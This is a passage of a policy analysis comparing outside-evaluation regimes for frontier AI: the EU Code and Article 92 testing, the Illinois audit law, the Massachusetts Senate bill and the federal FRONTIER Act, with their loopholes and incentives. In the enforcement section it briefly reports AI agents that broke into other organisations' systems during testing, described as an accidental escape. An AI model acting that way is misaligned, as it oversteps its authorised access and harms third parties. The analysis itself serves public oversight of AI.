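It is unsettled whether Meta needs outside evaluators anyway. The AI Office describes their involvement as a key element of managing systemic risk "as set out in" Article 55(1)(b), which covers signatories and non-signatories alike. But that article requires only that providers assess and mitigate systemic risks. It does not mention outsiders, and the recital treats internal testing as a legitimate option. Meta would have a respectable case in court, but its opponent would be a regulator that can demand its documents and test its model. Many companies in that position would find it cheaper to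 hire an evaluator.

### Do the exceptions swallow the rule?

On a sceptical reading, the two exceptions remove most of the duty. Because the Code accepts models that were on the market before July 2025, an old model can serve as a safe reference even if no outsider has ever tested it. The developer then runs the comparison itself, on light-weight benchmarks. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), which compares the practices of eight AI companies with the Code, summarises this exception as covering a model "already proven comparably safe". That wording is stricter than the Code, which accepts the developer's own judgement unless the AI Office challenges it.

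A model that was exempt from outside testing because it resembled its predecessor can also become the reference for its successor, provided the developer has completed the rest of the assessment. Suppose each new model scores 2% higher than the last, and the developer treats each increase as negligible. After ten models, the scores are about 22% higher (1.02^10 ≈ 1.22), and no outsider has tested any of the ten. The Code calls for a safety margin to cover uncertainty in these comparisons, but it does not require developers to compare a new model with one that outsiders have tested.

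The exception for a failed search also has weaknesses. An evaluator counts as qualified only after agreeing to protect any commercially confidential information it needs. A developer could offer a contract with secrecy clauses so broad that the best evaluators refuse it, then report that it found nobody qualified. The Code also sets no minimum fee. A company racing a competitor to release might be reluctant to wait eight working weeks for a 20-day public call and 20 days of testing.

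The Code's recitals partly explain these exceptions. They make the depth of scrutiny proportionate to the risk and state that signatories need not duplicate assessments that are still appropriate. When a developer releases a flagship model along with a smaller, cheaper version of it, a second full round of outside testing would probably reveal little and would occupy scarce evaluators. The chairs of the drafting group acknowledge "difficult trade-offs" and "challenging legal constraints" in a statement published with the Code, but they do not discuss these exceptions specifically.

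Under the Code, a company that uses no outside evaluator must also explain in its Model Report how it met the conditions for an exception. The AI Office receives that report without redactions, except those that national security law requires, and a company that relied on a false claim in it would have a weak defence against a fine.

This answer is strong for flagship models. Companies release them largely because they outscore earlier models, so a flagship will usually fail the benchmark condition if it is read honestly. A company that trails its rivals also can't easily avoid outside evaluation by citing a competitor's stronger model, because it must know the reference model in detail and rarely knows that much about a rival's closed system. The exception for similar models therefore seems likely to cover mainly smaller siblings and modest updates. The chain of small steps is a loophole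 within that group, but the Commission could close it by requiring every chain to start from a model tested by outsiders.

The failed-search exception is harder to defend in 2026 than it was in 2025. The AI Office selected 20 organisations for its July workshop partly because they had shown they could run high-quality evaluations. They may not all have been available or have covered every risk, but a developer that claims to have found no suitable evaluator now has more to explain.

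The reporting deadlines weaken the safeguard. The Model Report is due by the day the model goes on the market, but the AI Office can give a developer another 15 business days if it considers the developer to be acting in good faith. The interim report due in the meantime need not explain why the developer used no outside evaluator. The regulator could therefore first see an inadequate justification three weeks after release. The public might never see it, because the developer need not publish even a summary for a model that is similarly safe or safer in every respect.

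### The Commission's power to test a model itself

The AI Office can evaluate a general-purpose model directly, without relying on an evaluator hired by the provider. The European Commission's *Article 92* allows this to check compliance when the information the Office has requested is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risk. The Office must first consult the AI Board, where the member states are represented.

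An alert from the EU's scientific panel can prompt an investigation. The panel has up to 60 independent experts, and a simple majority can issue an alert, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*.

The Commission can also appoint independent experts to do the testing and can demand access to the model, including its source code. The demand must state its purpose, its legal basis, the deadline and the possible fines. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* calls this access the most significant part of Article 92.

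The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August, supplies the details. Evaluators may get broad access, covering the model's weights, the infrastructure that runs it, and everything the provider's own employees can use. The Commission can also order the provider to switch off logging that would record what the evaluators do. This keeps the provider from seeing how the evaluators test the model, just as the Code stops developers from studying their prompts.

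The Commission chooses the experts through an open call, from a standing list, by public procurement or directly from the scientific panel. The provider may object to the Commission's choice. When judging an expert's independence, the Commission must consider shared ownership, management, staff and resources, and any contract the expert has had with the provider or any other provider over at least the previous 12 months.

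That last test may cause problems, because the Code encourages developers to hire the best outside evaluators, and each contract then counts against the evaluator when the Commission needs its own expert. Under the regulation, the Commission considers such contracts, but they don't automatically disqualify an evaluator, which is probably wise in such a small field. The Commission may still have to choose between an expert with no ties to developers and one with recent experience of frontier models.

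After a bad result, the Commission can require a provider to reduce a risk, restrict a model's availability or recall it. In urgent cases, it can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if it finds an apparent breach of the Act and a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. It can also fine providers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for refusing access to a model. For a company with €500 million in turnover, the maximum fine is 3% of turnover, compared with about 0.2% per violation in California.

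The experts must keep business secrets confidential, and the regulation does not require the Commission to publish their findings. The public might therefore never see the results of an Article 92 evaluation, even if it were the most thorough outside test that any of these laws provides for.

### Enforcement since August 2026

So far the Commission has mostly asked questions. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, with extra questions on Article 55 for providers of models with systemic risk, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the Commission wanted to know how much access developers give outside evaluators, what they do with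 outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor models after release. She did not name the recipients.

The Commission took a harder tone after AI agents from two companies broke into other organisations' systems during the summer. On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told providers to "get their house in order" and reminded them that the Commission could evaluate and even recall models (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

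In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Both had already handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), which draws on the same report. An insufficient answer to a formal request is one of the grounds for an evaluation under Article 92, so the Commission may be moving towards one. By early December, it did not appear to have announced such an evaluation, or a fine, against any provider.

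The investigation may fail over whether the Act covers the incident. The Act exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers argue that incidents during testing therefore fall outside it. The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", and an agent that breaks into another company's computers has acted in the real world. But the Act defines that phrase in terms suited to planned trials, and an accidental escape fits the definition poorly.

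If the lawyers are right, the EU's testing rules have a large gap. Outside evaluators could be compulsory for the model a company sells but optional for a more powerful one its staff already use. The Code commits its signatories, including OpenAI and Anthropic, to assess models throughout development. But the Commission imposes fines for breaches of the Act, so a commitment in the Code that goes further than the Act may carry no penalty.

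Staffing is another limit. The Commission's evaluation unit had 36 people when the powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The Code's chairs had called for 100 in the AI safety unit and contrasted the EU's slow hiring with that of the UK's AI Security Institute, which recruited leading researchers by paying them well above normal government salaries. A team of 36 can read Model Reports from a dozen companies and question the weak ones, but it could hardly run several month-long evaluations at once. This is presumably why the implementing regulation devotes so much space to outside experts.

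The AI Office is also considering having evaluators work inside the companies for extended periods, with nearly the same access as employees. The European Commission's *Call for participants*, published on 27 November, announces a workshop on the idea for January 2027. Its questions include what the evaluators should be able to publish and on what grounds a company could delay or redact their findings.

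### High-risk systems: most providers certify themselves

The AI Act has a separate regime for "high-risk" systems, which borrows from the EU's older product safety rules. It covers AI used in sensitive areas such as hiring, credit, education, policing and border control, and AI that serves as a safety component in products such as lifts and medical devices. The risk comes from how people use a system, so a simple program that ranks job applicants can be high-risk while a far more powerful chatbot may not be.

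Under Article 43, most providers of systems on the list of sensitive uses check their own compliance. They review their quality management and technical documentation against the Act's requirements, sign a declaration and put the system on the market. Of the listed systems, only biometric ones, such as those that recognise faces, may need assessment by a "notified body", a certification organisation that a member state has designated. Their providers can still choose to assess themselves if they fully apply official technical standards. AI in regulated products follows the rules for the product, so if a medical device already needs an outside certificate, its AI is examined in the same procedure.

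According to the Act's recitals, certifiers have limited experience with AI, so the legislators wanted to restrict outside assessment at first. Much the same concern about a shortage of auditors led California's committee to propose a late start for audits.

When a notified body takes part, it has powers that the Code's evaluators lack. It can run its own tests if the provider's do not satisfy it, and it can obtain access to the trained model if other ways of checking have failed. The provider cannot lawfully sell the system without the body's certificate. However, the provider still chooses the body and pays its fees. Other areas of law determine whether a certifier is liable to people harmed by a product it approved.

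Hardly any of this applies yet, because the EU postponed the high-risk rules in 2026 through a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The rules for the listed uses were due in August 2026 and now apply from 2 December 2027. The rules for AI in regulated products were due in August 2027 and now apply from 2 August 2028.

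## Illinois and Massachusetts: auditing the company or testing the model

Signatories of the EU's Code must normally have outsiders test their models. Illinois will instead have outsiders audit the companies, and a bill in Massachusetts would require both.

Illinois's SB 315 passed the legislature quickly with bipartisan support. Senator Mary Edly-Allen filed the first of its four floor amendments on 11 May 2026, and the Senate passed the bill 52 to 5 ten days later. The House, where Representative Daniel Didech sponsored it, passed it 110 to 0 on 27 May, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), by the law firm Cooley, describes the bill's main novelty as "independent verification", in contrast to the self-reported compliance that earlier laws rely on, although the auditor has less to verify than that phrase suggests.

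### What the Illinois auditor does

The duties to write and follow a safety framework and to hire an auditor both begin on 1 January 2028. A company that has just become a large developer has 90 days to hire an auditor. The Act sets no deadline for finishing an audit, so the first reports may not appear until late 2028 or 2029.

The auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" and have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. An accounting firm can therefore hire people with the technical knowledge it lacks. According to Developments Today's *Illinois moves toward mandatory outside audits for frontier AI labs*, supporters of the bill expected developers to turn to Deloitte, EY, KPMG or PwC, or possibly to members of the AI Evaluator Forum, a coalition of small research groups that evaluate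 models. An accountant would be good at determining whether a safety check ran all year or only in the week before the audit, but a research group would be more likely to notice if the check did nothing to improve safety.

The ban on financial interests between auditor and developer rules out an audit firm that owns shares in the developer and an evaluation start-up in which the developer has invested. The auditor's fee must not depend on the result. The Act does not define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether a large consulting contract with the developer would disqualify a firm. The audit report must describe how the firm manages conflicts of interest and disclose those of the staff involved, but this might not reveal such a contract.

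Auditors are entitled to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the Act. The developer may make them read the documents on its premises, forbid them to take notes or copies, and bind them to confidentiality. A strict ban on notes could conflict with the Act's requirements, because auditing standards generally call for working papers that support the auditor's conclusions. The clause covers "materials" and does not mention the model. To query the model, an auditor would have to argue that doing so was necessary for checking compliance, which it usually isn't.

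The audit covers only the section of the Act on frameworks, release reports, summaries of internal risk and truthful statements. The duty to report safety incidents is in another section, so a developer that hid an incident from the state could in principle still get a clean audit report, unless the auditor noticed that the company had also broken a promise in its framework about handling incidents.

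At the end of the audit, the auditor writes a report stating whether the developer has "substantially complied". The report must describe and explain any material deviations, recommend improvements, set out the audit's methods, and assess the developer's internal controls in detail. The lead auditor signs it.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General. The developer decides what to redact, on much the same grounds as in California. Under the Illinois General Assembly's text, officials who ask for access to the report also get it "with redactions", so they have no right to see more than the public does. The Attorney General could presumably obtain the full version in a lawsuit, but would first have to suspect a problem from the redacted one.

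A developer is not penalized for a bad report alone and does not have to follow the auditor's recommendations. But breaking its own framework is a violation, as is failing to have the audit done, so a report that documents a breach of the framework gives the Attorney General most of the evidence needed for a case. Only the Attorney General can sue, and the maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

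The Act also lets a developer follow a federal standard instead if the emergency management agency has designated that standard. The agency may designate a standard only if its incident-reporting rules are substantially equivalent to Illinois's or stricter, it aims to control catastrophic risk in a substantially equivalent way, and it requires independent third-party audits at least as demanding as Illinois's. A developer that chooses the federal standard and fails to meet it violates Illinois law. A federal standard without an audit therefore cannot replace the state's rules by this route, though Congress could still override them outright. The FRONTIER Act, which contains a similar yearly audit, might qualify.

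### How a careless company passes

In a hypothetical example, auditors visit two developers in 2028. The first promised in its framework to test its model on 50 multiple-choice chemistry questions before each release. If the model gets more than 95% right, a committee will "discuss possible mitigations". The latest model scored 97%. The committee discussed possible mitigations for twenty minutes and released the model unchanged. The auditor finds the questions, the score and the meeting minutes, and reports full compliance.

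The second developer promised that outside chemists would red-team its model for six weeks, and that it would not release the model until it had fixed every vulnerability they found. One chemist fell ill, and the team stopped after five weeks. By then it had found eleven vulnerabilities, and the company had fixed them all. The auditor may well record a material deviation, and the Attorney General could sue. Someone comparing the two audit reports would conclude that the first company was safer.

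A sensible auditor could soften this result. Because the standard is whether a company "substantially complied", the auditor could excuse a missing week. The assessment of internal controls must also cover whether the senior staff in charge have real authority, so the auditor could point out that the first company's committee had no power to delay a release. But the Act does not require the auditor to judge whether 95% is a reasonable threshold, or whether a quiz can measure the danger at all.

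Audits like this are still useful for catching broken promises. In California, a nonprofit watchdog noticed that OpenAI's release reports lacked the risk tiers the company had promised in its framework. An auditor with access to the framework and the internal records would probably have noticed within days, and could also have found out whether the company had ever assigned the tiers.

### Why take testing out of the developer's hands

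Somebody has to test the first company's model to find out that it is dangerous, and there are good reasons to want a tester who does not work for the developer.

One problem with self-testing is that developers have an incentive to stop early. The imaginary chatbot company promised to add a filter if its model answered more than 60% of the test questions correctly. Suppose the model had scored 58% on the first run. The staff know that clearer instructions or a few worked examples might raise the score, and that a higher score would mean extra work and perhaps a delay. They could avoid both without falsifying anything by deciding that the test is finished.

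Open-ended red-teaming has the same problem, which a simple model makes clearer. Let *c* be the cost of another week of attacks, *p* the chance that the week turns up a serious flaw, *D* the developer's loss if that flaw came to light after release, and *E* the loss to everyone else. If the company can cheaply fix whatever it finds, another week pays for the developer when

*pD* > *c*,

but it is worthwhile for society when

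*p*(*D* + *E*) > *c*.

Suppose another week of testing costs $5 million in salaries and lost sales and has a 10% chance of finding a flaw that, if missed, would cost the developer $20 million and other people $200 million. On average, the week is worth $2 million to the developer and $22 million to society. A company that counted only its own losses would stop testing, even though the benefit to society is more than four times the cost.

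An outside evaluator on a fixed fee also saves money by stopping early, so a testing mandate works better if it gives evaluators enough time and some reward for finding flaws.

Outside testing can also make a good result more believable. Suppose, for illustration, that one in ten new models has a serious flaw, and that developers who test themselves would announce a clean result for every sound model and for 80% of the flawed ones. A clean result then lowers the chance of a flaw only from 10% to about 8% (0.08/0.98). If an outside evaluator would also clear every sound model but only 30% of the flawed ones, its clean report lowers the chance to about 3% (0.03/0.93). A reassuring report is generally weak evidence if it would probably have been issued either way. This hurts careful developers too, because outsiders can't easily tell their honest results from anyone else's.

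Outsiders may also know things the developer's staff do not. Judging whether a model really helps someone make a nerve agent or shut down a power grid is easier for people who have worked on such problems, and an AI company may employ few of them. An outside team can be worth hiring even if it is no better than the company's own, as long as it misses different things. A team that has broken one company's model can also try the same attack on another company's.

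None of this means that developers should stop testing, and the Massachusetts bill would keep their tests and add an outsider's.

### Massachusetts: an outside evaluation every 120 days

The frontier AI chapter is Section 164 of S.3228, a bill mostly about other subjects. The Massachusetts Taxpayers Foundation's *MTF Summary of the Senate Mass Wins Act* (2026) describes a $575 million economic development bill with 365 policy sections. According to the Daily Hampshire Gazette's *Senators pad $575 million economic development bill* (2026), senators passed it just after midnight on 24 July 2026, along with a controversial change to a tax rebate law that voters had approved.

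The Massachusetts General Court's *Amendment S.3228* (2026) identifies the text as an earlier bill, S.3178, printed as amended. The AI chapter in that earlier version, the Massachusetts Senate's *Senate No. 3178*, resembled California's law and had no audit requirement. Senator Rush's amendment 471, set out in the Massachusetts Senate's *Senate No. 3224* (2026), added the outside checks. State senator Will Brownsberger's *Economic Development Bill* lists it among the amendments that the Senate adopted.

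The amendment includes a yearly compliance audit provision worded almost the same as Illinois's, and adds two steps that no other state has.

A large developer would first have to publish a *risk report* and update it at least every 180 days. The report would cover the models the developer has released and any materially more capable models it uses internally. For each type of catastrophic risk, the developer would have to estimate how much danger remains after its safeguards and give enough evidence and reasoning for a reasonable person to reach a similar conclusion. California requires only a summary of the assessments called for by the company's own framework.

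The developer would then have to hire at least one outside evaluator to assess the same risks independently. The evaluator would also consider how far the models can automate AI research, since that could increase other dangers or make them harder to monitor. It would judge the reasoning and redactions in the developer's risk report and state any disagreement with the report's conclusions.

The first company in the example would therefore fare much worse in Massachusetts than in Illinois. The evaluator would not have to accept the company's 95% threshold and could report that a model scoring 97% is dangerous, or that the quiz is not evidence either way.

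| | Illinois audit | Massachusetts evaluation (Senate text) |
|---|---|---|
| What the outsider judges | Whether the developer followed its framework and the publication rules | How large each catastrophic risk is, and whether the developer's risk report is sound |
| Frequency | Yearly | At least every 120 days |
| Start | January 2028 | January 2027 |
| Access | Records | Records, the most capable models, and answers to questions |
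| Who publishes the report | The developer | The evaluator; the developer links to it |
| Penalty for skipping it | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | Unclear |

The amendment does not expressly require the evaluator to run tests or attack the model, and it sets no minimum amount of testing. But it entitles evaluators to use the developer's most capable models and requires them to publish their methods. An evaluator that only read the developer's results would have trouble calling its assessment independent.

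The 120-day rule interacts oddly with the 180-day one because the developer must also engage an evaluator within 30 days of publishing each risk report. If a company published as rarely as possible, those engagements would be at least 150 days apart. Read strictly, the 120-day rule would then require an extra evaluation in between, making about four a year. A company that updated its risk report every 120 days would need only three. The drafters may not have intended this, but it gives developers a reason to publish more often.

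Evaluations would take place on a fixed schedule, whereas the EU's Code requires outside tests before a model goes on the market. A model released the day after an evaluation could be on sale for almost four months before the next one. However, evaluators' right to use the most capable models has no exception for unreleased ones, so they could examine a model while it was still in internal use. In the EU, it is disputed whether the law covers such models.

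### Who picks and pays the evaluator

The developer would choose the evaluator. It could hire several, such as a chemistry laboratory for weapons and a security firm for cyberattacks, as long as together they covered everything.

The independence test closely follows the EU Code's and goes further than Illinois's ban on financial interests. Before accepting a job, each evaluator must certify its independence in writing to the Attorney General, listing its funding for the job and any other current or recent work for the company. An official could use this to see that an evaluator earned most of its income from one client, but the text, like the Code, doesn't specify what percentage of income would make an evaluator dependent.

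The amendment is also meant to make evaluators less dependent on the developers they test. It directs the Attorney General to provide government funding for evaluators, if the legislature appropriates any, or to arrange a pooled fund. A developer may pay its evaluator directly only if neither source exists, and the payment must be at reasonable market rates and cannot depend on the result. The Attorney General may also publish ratings of evaluators, based partly on their record of finding real risks. These ratings would reward evaluators for continuing to look for risks, but might also tempt them to exaggerate what they find.

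The Attorney General would have a year after the law takes effect to develop the plan for funding and qualification standards, but evaluations would start in January 2027. The first evaluators would therefore probably work for ordinary fees and without official standards.

Evaluators would have broad access, though the text defines it in less detail than the EU's Code does. They would be entitled to reasonable answers from the developer to relevant questions. The text does not guarantee them a version of the model with its safeguards removed, computing power or a minimum amount of time, so they would have to argue that these were "reasonably necessary". As in Illinois, the developer could limit note-taking and require evaluators to work on its premises, but in Massachusetts the developer's security rules would also have to be reasonable.

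### What a bad evaluation would lead to

The evaluator would publish its own report within 30 days of delivering it to the developer, with redactions only for reasons such as trade secrets and security. The developer could not replace the report with a summary, but it would probably still decide what to redact, because the clause the amendment relies on gives developers that power.

*OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown* (Ryan, 2026) reported that the state could not use the findings to halt AI development. A company whose model was found to pose a high risk could post the link to the findings and keep selling the model.

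A developer could still face legal consequences, because the bill has the same ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk as California's law. If an evaluator published strong evidence that a risk was not low and the developer kept calling it low, the developer would have trouble showing that it spoke reasonably and in good faith.

The penalty for not hiring an evaluator is less certain. Illinois's penalty clause expressly covers a developer that fails to have its audit. The clause in S.3178 lists missing documents, false statements, unreported incidents and breaches of the framework, but not failure to hire an evaluator, and amendment 471 left it unchanged. The Attorney General could argue that a company with no evaluation has failed to publish the required link to one, but the company could answer that it had nothing to link to. The bill is unfinished, so legislators can still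 close this gap by adding a few words.

### Who supports which measure

OpenAI and Anthropic agree on Illinois and disagree on Massachusetts.

Anthropic says it was the first AI lab to support SB 315, according to Askhoma's *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America's Strongest AI Safety Bill*, a repost of a *WIRED* article. OpenAI also endorsed SB 315, after earlier backing another Illinois bill that contained a liability shield. Its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, stressed the value of clear expectations about safety and accountability. According to Developments Today, he also told *WIRED* that OpenAI's policy strategy now centres on getting a series of state laws passed. A company with that strategy would want other states to copy Illinois.

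Anthropic wants stricter state laws while there is no federal standard, and it calls the Massachusetts proposal "the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country". The advocacy groups Encode and Secure AI Project also support it, while OpenAI and Google oppose it, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*. The article gives no reasons for Google's position. In letters to lawmakers in August, OpenAI asked for a yearly audit like Illinois's and warned of "fragmented oversight".

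Donnie Fowler, who runs OpenAI's state policy, compared the Illinois audit to an annual car inspection that checks the brake lights and windscreen wipers. He told Ryan that the Massachusetts evaluations would be like taking the engine apart and putting it back together every few months. The comparison is too generous to Illinois, because a car inspector checks brakes against a state standard, while the Illinois auditor checks whether the developer followed a plan that it wrote itself.

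Fowler is right that the evaluations would take much more work. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the EU's Code, so they already need outside tests for many of the new models they sell in Europe. The Massachusetts text does not prevent an evaluator from building on those tests, as long as its assessment is still independent and current.

OpenAI also argues that the reviews would slow the release of cybersecurity models that could protect people against the risks lawmakers fear. This is a serious concern, since people could be harmed while a good defensive tool is delayed. But the amendment does not require developers to wait for an evaluation before releasing a model, so any delay would be indirect. For instance, engineers might have less time for the launch because they are answering the evaluator's questions, or the company might prefer not to release a model just before a critical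 report. The objection would be much stronger against a law that required approval before release.

Fragmentation is a better argument. If ten states defined a qualified evaluator in ten different ways, they could waste a lot of scarce expertise, and Levi and colleagues describe the state AI laws as an emerging patchwork. But the case for uniformity doesn't favour either rule, because all the states could copy Massachusetts as easily as Illinois. Congress could settle the matter, but it has neither passed a national framework nor stopped states from passing their own laws. It rejected a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in 2025, and a later attempt to attach a similar measure to defence legislation also failed, as PYMNTS recounts.

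Supporters in both states say such rules will not hold back the industry. When he signed SB 315, Governor Pritzker called Illinois a "national leader in setting guardrails for responsible innovation and growth" (JURIST, *Illinois governor enacts legislation holding AI companies accountable for safety risks*, 2026). Senator Barry Finegold, who sponsored the Massachusetts AI provisions, said in October that AI regulation should be a federal priority, but that states should step in with safeguards while supporting innovation (Moberg, *Massachusetts lawmaker says AI growth and guardrails can coexist*, 2026).

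The trade groups oppose even the milder measure, complaining that Illinois acted prematurely. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights considers this complaint weak, and the audit duty does not start until almost eighteen months after the governor signed the Act.

The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) and the Software and Information Industry Association (SIIA) made a similar case in Massachusetts on 1 July about an earlier draft, H.5227, which contained only a yearly audit starting in January 2027. CCIA and SIIA (2026) warned of "process for process's sake" and asked legislators to study the idea first, as Virginia has done. Virginia told a state department to find out whether objective measures of AI risk exist and whether the state could license and oversee organisations that verify AI systems.

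The letter's concern for small businesses and start-ups "who can afford such burdens the least" is misplaced, because the letter itself describes the draft as requiring audits only of large frontier developers.

The complaint about missing standards is stronger, and it applies even more to what the Senate passed three weeks later. A compliance auditor can borrow methods from other industries, where checking a company's records against its promises is long-established. No comparable body of practice exists for judging how much risk of a biological attack remains after a model's safeguards, so two competent evaluators could test the same model and disagree. A study might narrow that disagreement, but practice is likely to narrow it faster, especially if evaluators must publish their methods and the state can compare them. An early start is easier to defend in Massachusetts than elsewhere, because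 a mistaken evaluation there could embarrass a company but could not keep its model off the market.

### In conference until 5 January

The House had passed its own version, H.5576, by 148 votes to 2 on 8 July, without any provisions on frontier AI. It rejected the Senate's substitute, and on 30 July the two chambers appointed a conference committee to negotiate a common text. The six members are Senators Finegold, Rodrigues and Durant and Representatives Michlewitz, Fiola and Soter, according to Mendelsohn.

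In early December Michlewitz, who chairs the House budget committee, said lawmakers might not finish all twelve bills then in conference, while his Senate counterpart Rodrigues was optimistic. Even if both chambers pass the same text by the deadline, Governor Maura Healey would also have to agree. Her original economic development proposal did not include the AI safeguards that the Senate passed.

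The negotiators could keep the AI chapter in a weaker form. If they deleted the subsection on evaluations and kept the yearly audit, Massachusetts would have roughly the law OpenAI has asked for. They will probably have to edit the chapter anyway, because the outside checks start on 1 January in the Senate's text, four days before the deadline for passing the bill.

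## The federal FRONTIER Act and California's SB 813: independent verification organisations

The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, would require both audits of whether a developer keeps its own promises, as Illinois will, and outside assessments of the danger its AI poses, as the Massachusetts Senate wants. The requirements would apply nationwide, and only organisations with a federal licence, which the bill calls independent verification organisations (IVOs), could do the danger assessments.

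Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the bill in July 2026 with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. They drew it from a broader proposal, the Great American AI Act (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026). Under that proposal, the director of the Commerce Department's AI standards centre would have licensed the verifiers, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The new bill would have an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security license them instead, a post it would create.

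The bill will expire if Congress does not pass it by 3 January 2027, though its sponsors can introduce it again. In September, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that sources saw only one viable option before 2027, a different bill that Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were still writing.

### Two tiers of developer

The bill would require every "large" developer to have a yearly audit of its compliance with its own framework. A "very large" developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development costs over three years, would also have to retain an IVO. A lab that had spent $30 billion on AI development but had only $4 billion in revenue would therefore need an auditor but no IVO, regardless of how dangerous its models were. The Under Secretary could raise these thresholds by regulation but not lower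 them.

The audit clause follows Illinois's closely, with a few improvements. The auditor would have access to staff and systems as well as documents. A violation could cost up to $1 million for each day it continued, so a month's delay in hiring an auditor could cost $30 million.

The bill also directs the Under Secretary to set minimum requirements for safety frameworks within 180 days of enactment. The Illinois Act gives no state official that power, so a developer can promise to "discuss possible mitigations" and pass its audit by discussing them. A federal rule could forbid such a weak commitment. But the bill requires the rules only to address listed topics, such as risk thresholds and cybersecurity, and the Under Secretary could do that without demanding much of developers.

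The IVO would have the wider job of judging whether the developer's framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards are adequate, and it would have to consider models the company uses only internally. It would decide how often to report, but would have to do so at least every six months.

This duty would begin a year after the Under Secretary licensed the first IVO able to take a client. If Congress passed the bill in March 2027 and the first licence came at the end of that year, developers would have until the end of 2028 to retain an IVO, and the first report might arrive in mid-2029. The delay is sensible because no licensed verifiers exist yet. But licensing one small IVO with room for one client would start the one-year period for every very large developer.

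### Weighing benefits against catastrophe

The IVO must decide whether the developer has reached "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The text from the U.S. House of Representatives defines this as mitigation adequate to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and magnitude of each. The natural reading is a comparison of expected values. A model passes if

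*B* > *p* × *L*,

where *B* is its expected benefit over a year, *p* the chance that it contributes to a catastrophe in that year, and *L* the loss if it does.

Suppose a model brings $20 billion in benefits a year but could cause a catastrophe that would kill a million people. At $13 million a life, close to the value US agencies use in assessing safety rules, the loss would be $13 trillion. The model passes if the yearly chance of catastrophe is below 20/13,000, or about one in 650. If five companies each ran a model just under that limit for ten years, the chance of at least one such catastrophe would be about 7%. Nuclear regulators require the chance of a major accident at a power plant to be far lower.

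The test also leaves out cheap improvements to a model that already passes. If the same model had an expected yearly loss of $5 billion and a $100 million filter would halve that loss, the filter would be worth buying. But the model's benefits would outweigh its risk even without the filter, and an IVO's report need list only the corrective actions "necessary to achieve acceptable levels" of mitigation.

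Nobody knows *p* with any precision either. One competent verifier might estimate it at one in 100 and another at one in 10,000, and in this example they would reach different verdicts. The benefits are easier to estimate, but also easier to inflate. The bill does not specify whose benefits count, so a developer could cite its customers' projected gains for years ahead.

Still, the test at least addresses whether a model is too dangerous to use. It can also allow a model that helps both defenders and attackers find software flaws, which a rule against all serious risk would ban. The Under Secretary must set minimum requirements for assessments and could use them to fix much of the problem, for instance by requiring IVOs to assume the higher end of a plausible range for *p*.

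### Getting and keeping a licence

An organisation that wants a licence must submit a plan that sets out its tests and methods, how it will keep them current, how it will prescribe fixes and check that developers make them, and the qualifications of its staff and subcontractors. The Under Secretary must find every element of the plan adequate and the applicant independent of the AI industry as a whole, whereas Illinois requires independence only from the client.

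The regulations must require IVOs to report their sources of funding and revenue and to check their staff and leaders for ties to the industry. The bill leaves the rest to the Under Secretary, including whether an IVO's fee may depend on its findings, but it forbids such fees for the yearly compliance audit. The developer chooses its IVO and presumably pays it, since the bill contains nothing like the pooled fund in the Massachusetts text.

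Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent verification, favours this design because it sets one public standard and lets competing verifiers find better ways to test whether developers meet it. A testing method written into a statute could be obsolete within a year. Competition helps only if it rewards good testing, but developers may choose lenient verifiers, which the licence is supposed to prevent.

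The Under Secretary must revoke an IVO's licence if, among other grounds, the IVO misled the government about its plan, lost its independence or let its methods become obsolete. The IVO also loses its licence if models it verified fail to reach acceptable levels of mitigation. Its only defence is to show that it identified the fault in a report, that it recommended an adequate remedy, and that the developer's inaction, not any fault in the IVO's own work, caused the failure.

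This should make a verifier think hard before approving a model, especially as the bill also shields licensed IVOs from most lawsuits over a catastrophe. But catastrophes are too rare to reliably expose bad verifiers. If a lax IVO approved a model with a one in 500 chance of catastrophe each year, there would be a 98% chance of no catastrophe in ten years (0.998^10), and by then the people who approved it might have retired.

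Repeat assessments would work faster, because an IVO that expected another team to redo a tenth of its work would have a reason to be careful this year, whether or not anything went wrong. The bill would let the Under Secretary order an extra assessment at any time, including one to reproduce an IVO's findings, but it does not require any.

The defence could lead a cautious IVO to recommend sixty fixes in every report, so that whatever failed later would be on the list. The developer and the government would then struggle to tell the urgent fixes from those included only to protect the IVO. Commercial pressure encourages leniency instead, because a client can take its next contract to a less demanding firm. That pressure is probably stronger, since it recurs at every contract renewal, while revocation may never happen.

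### From a bad report to an emergency order

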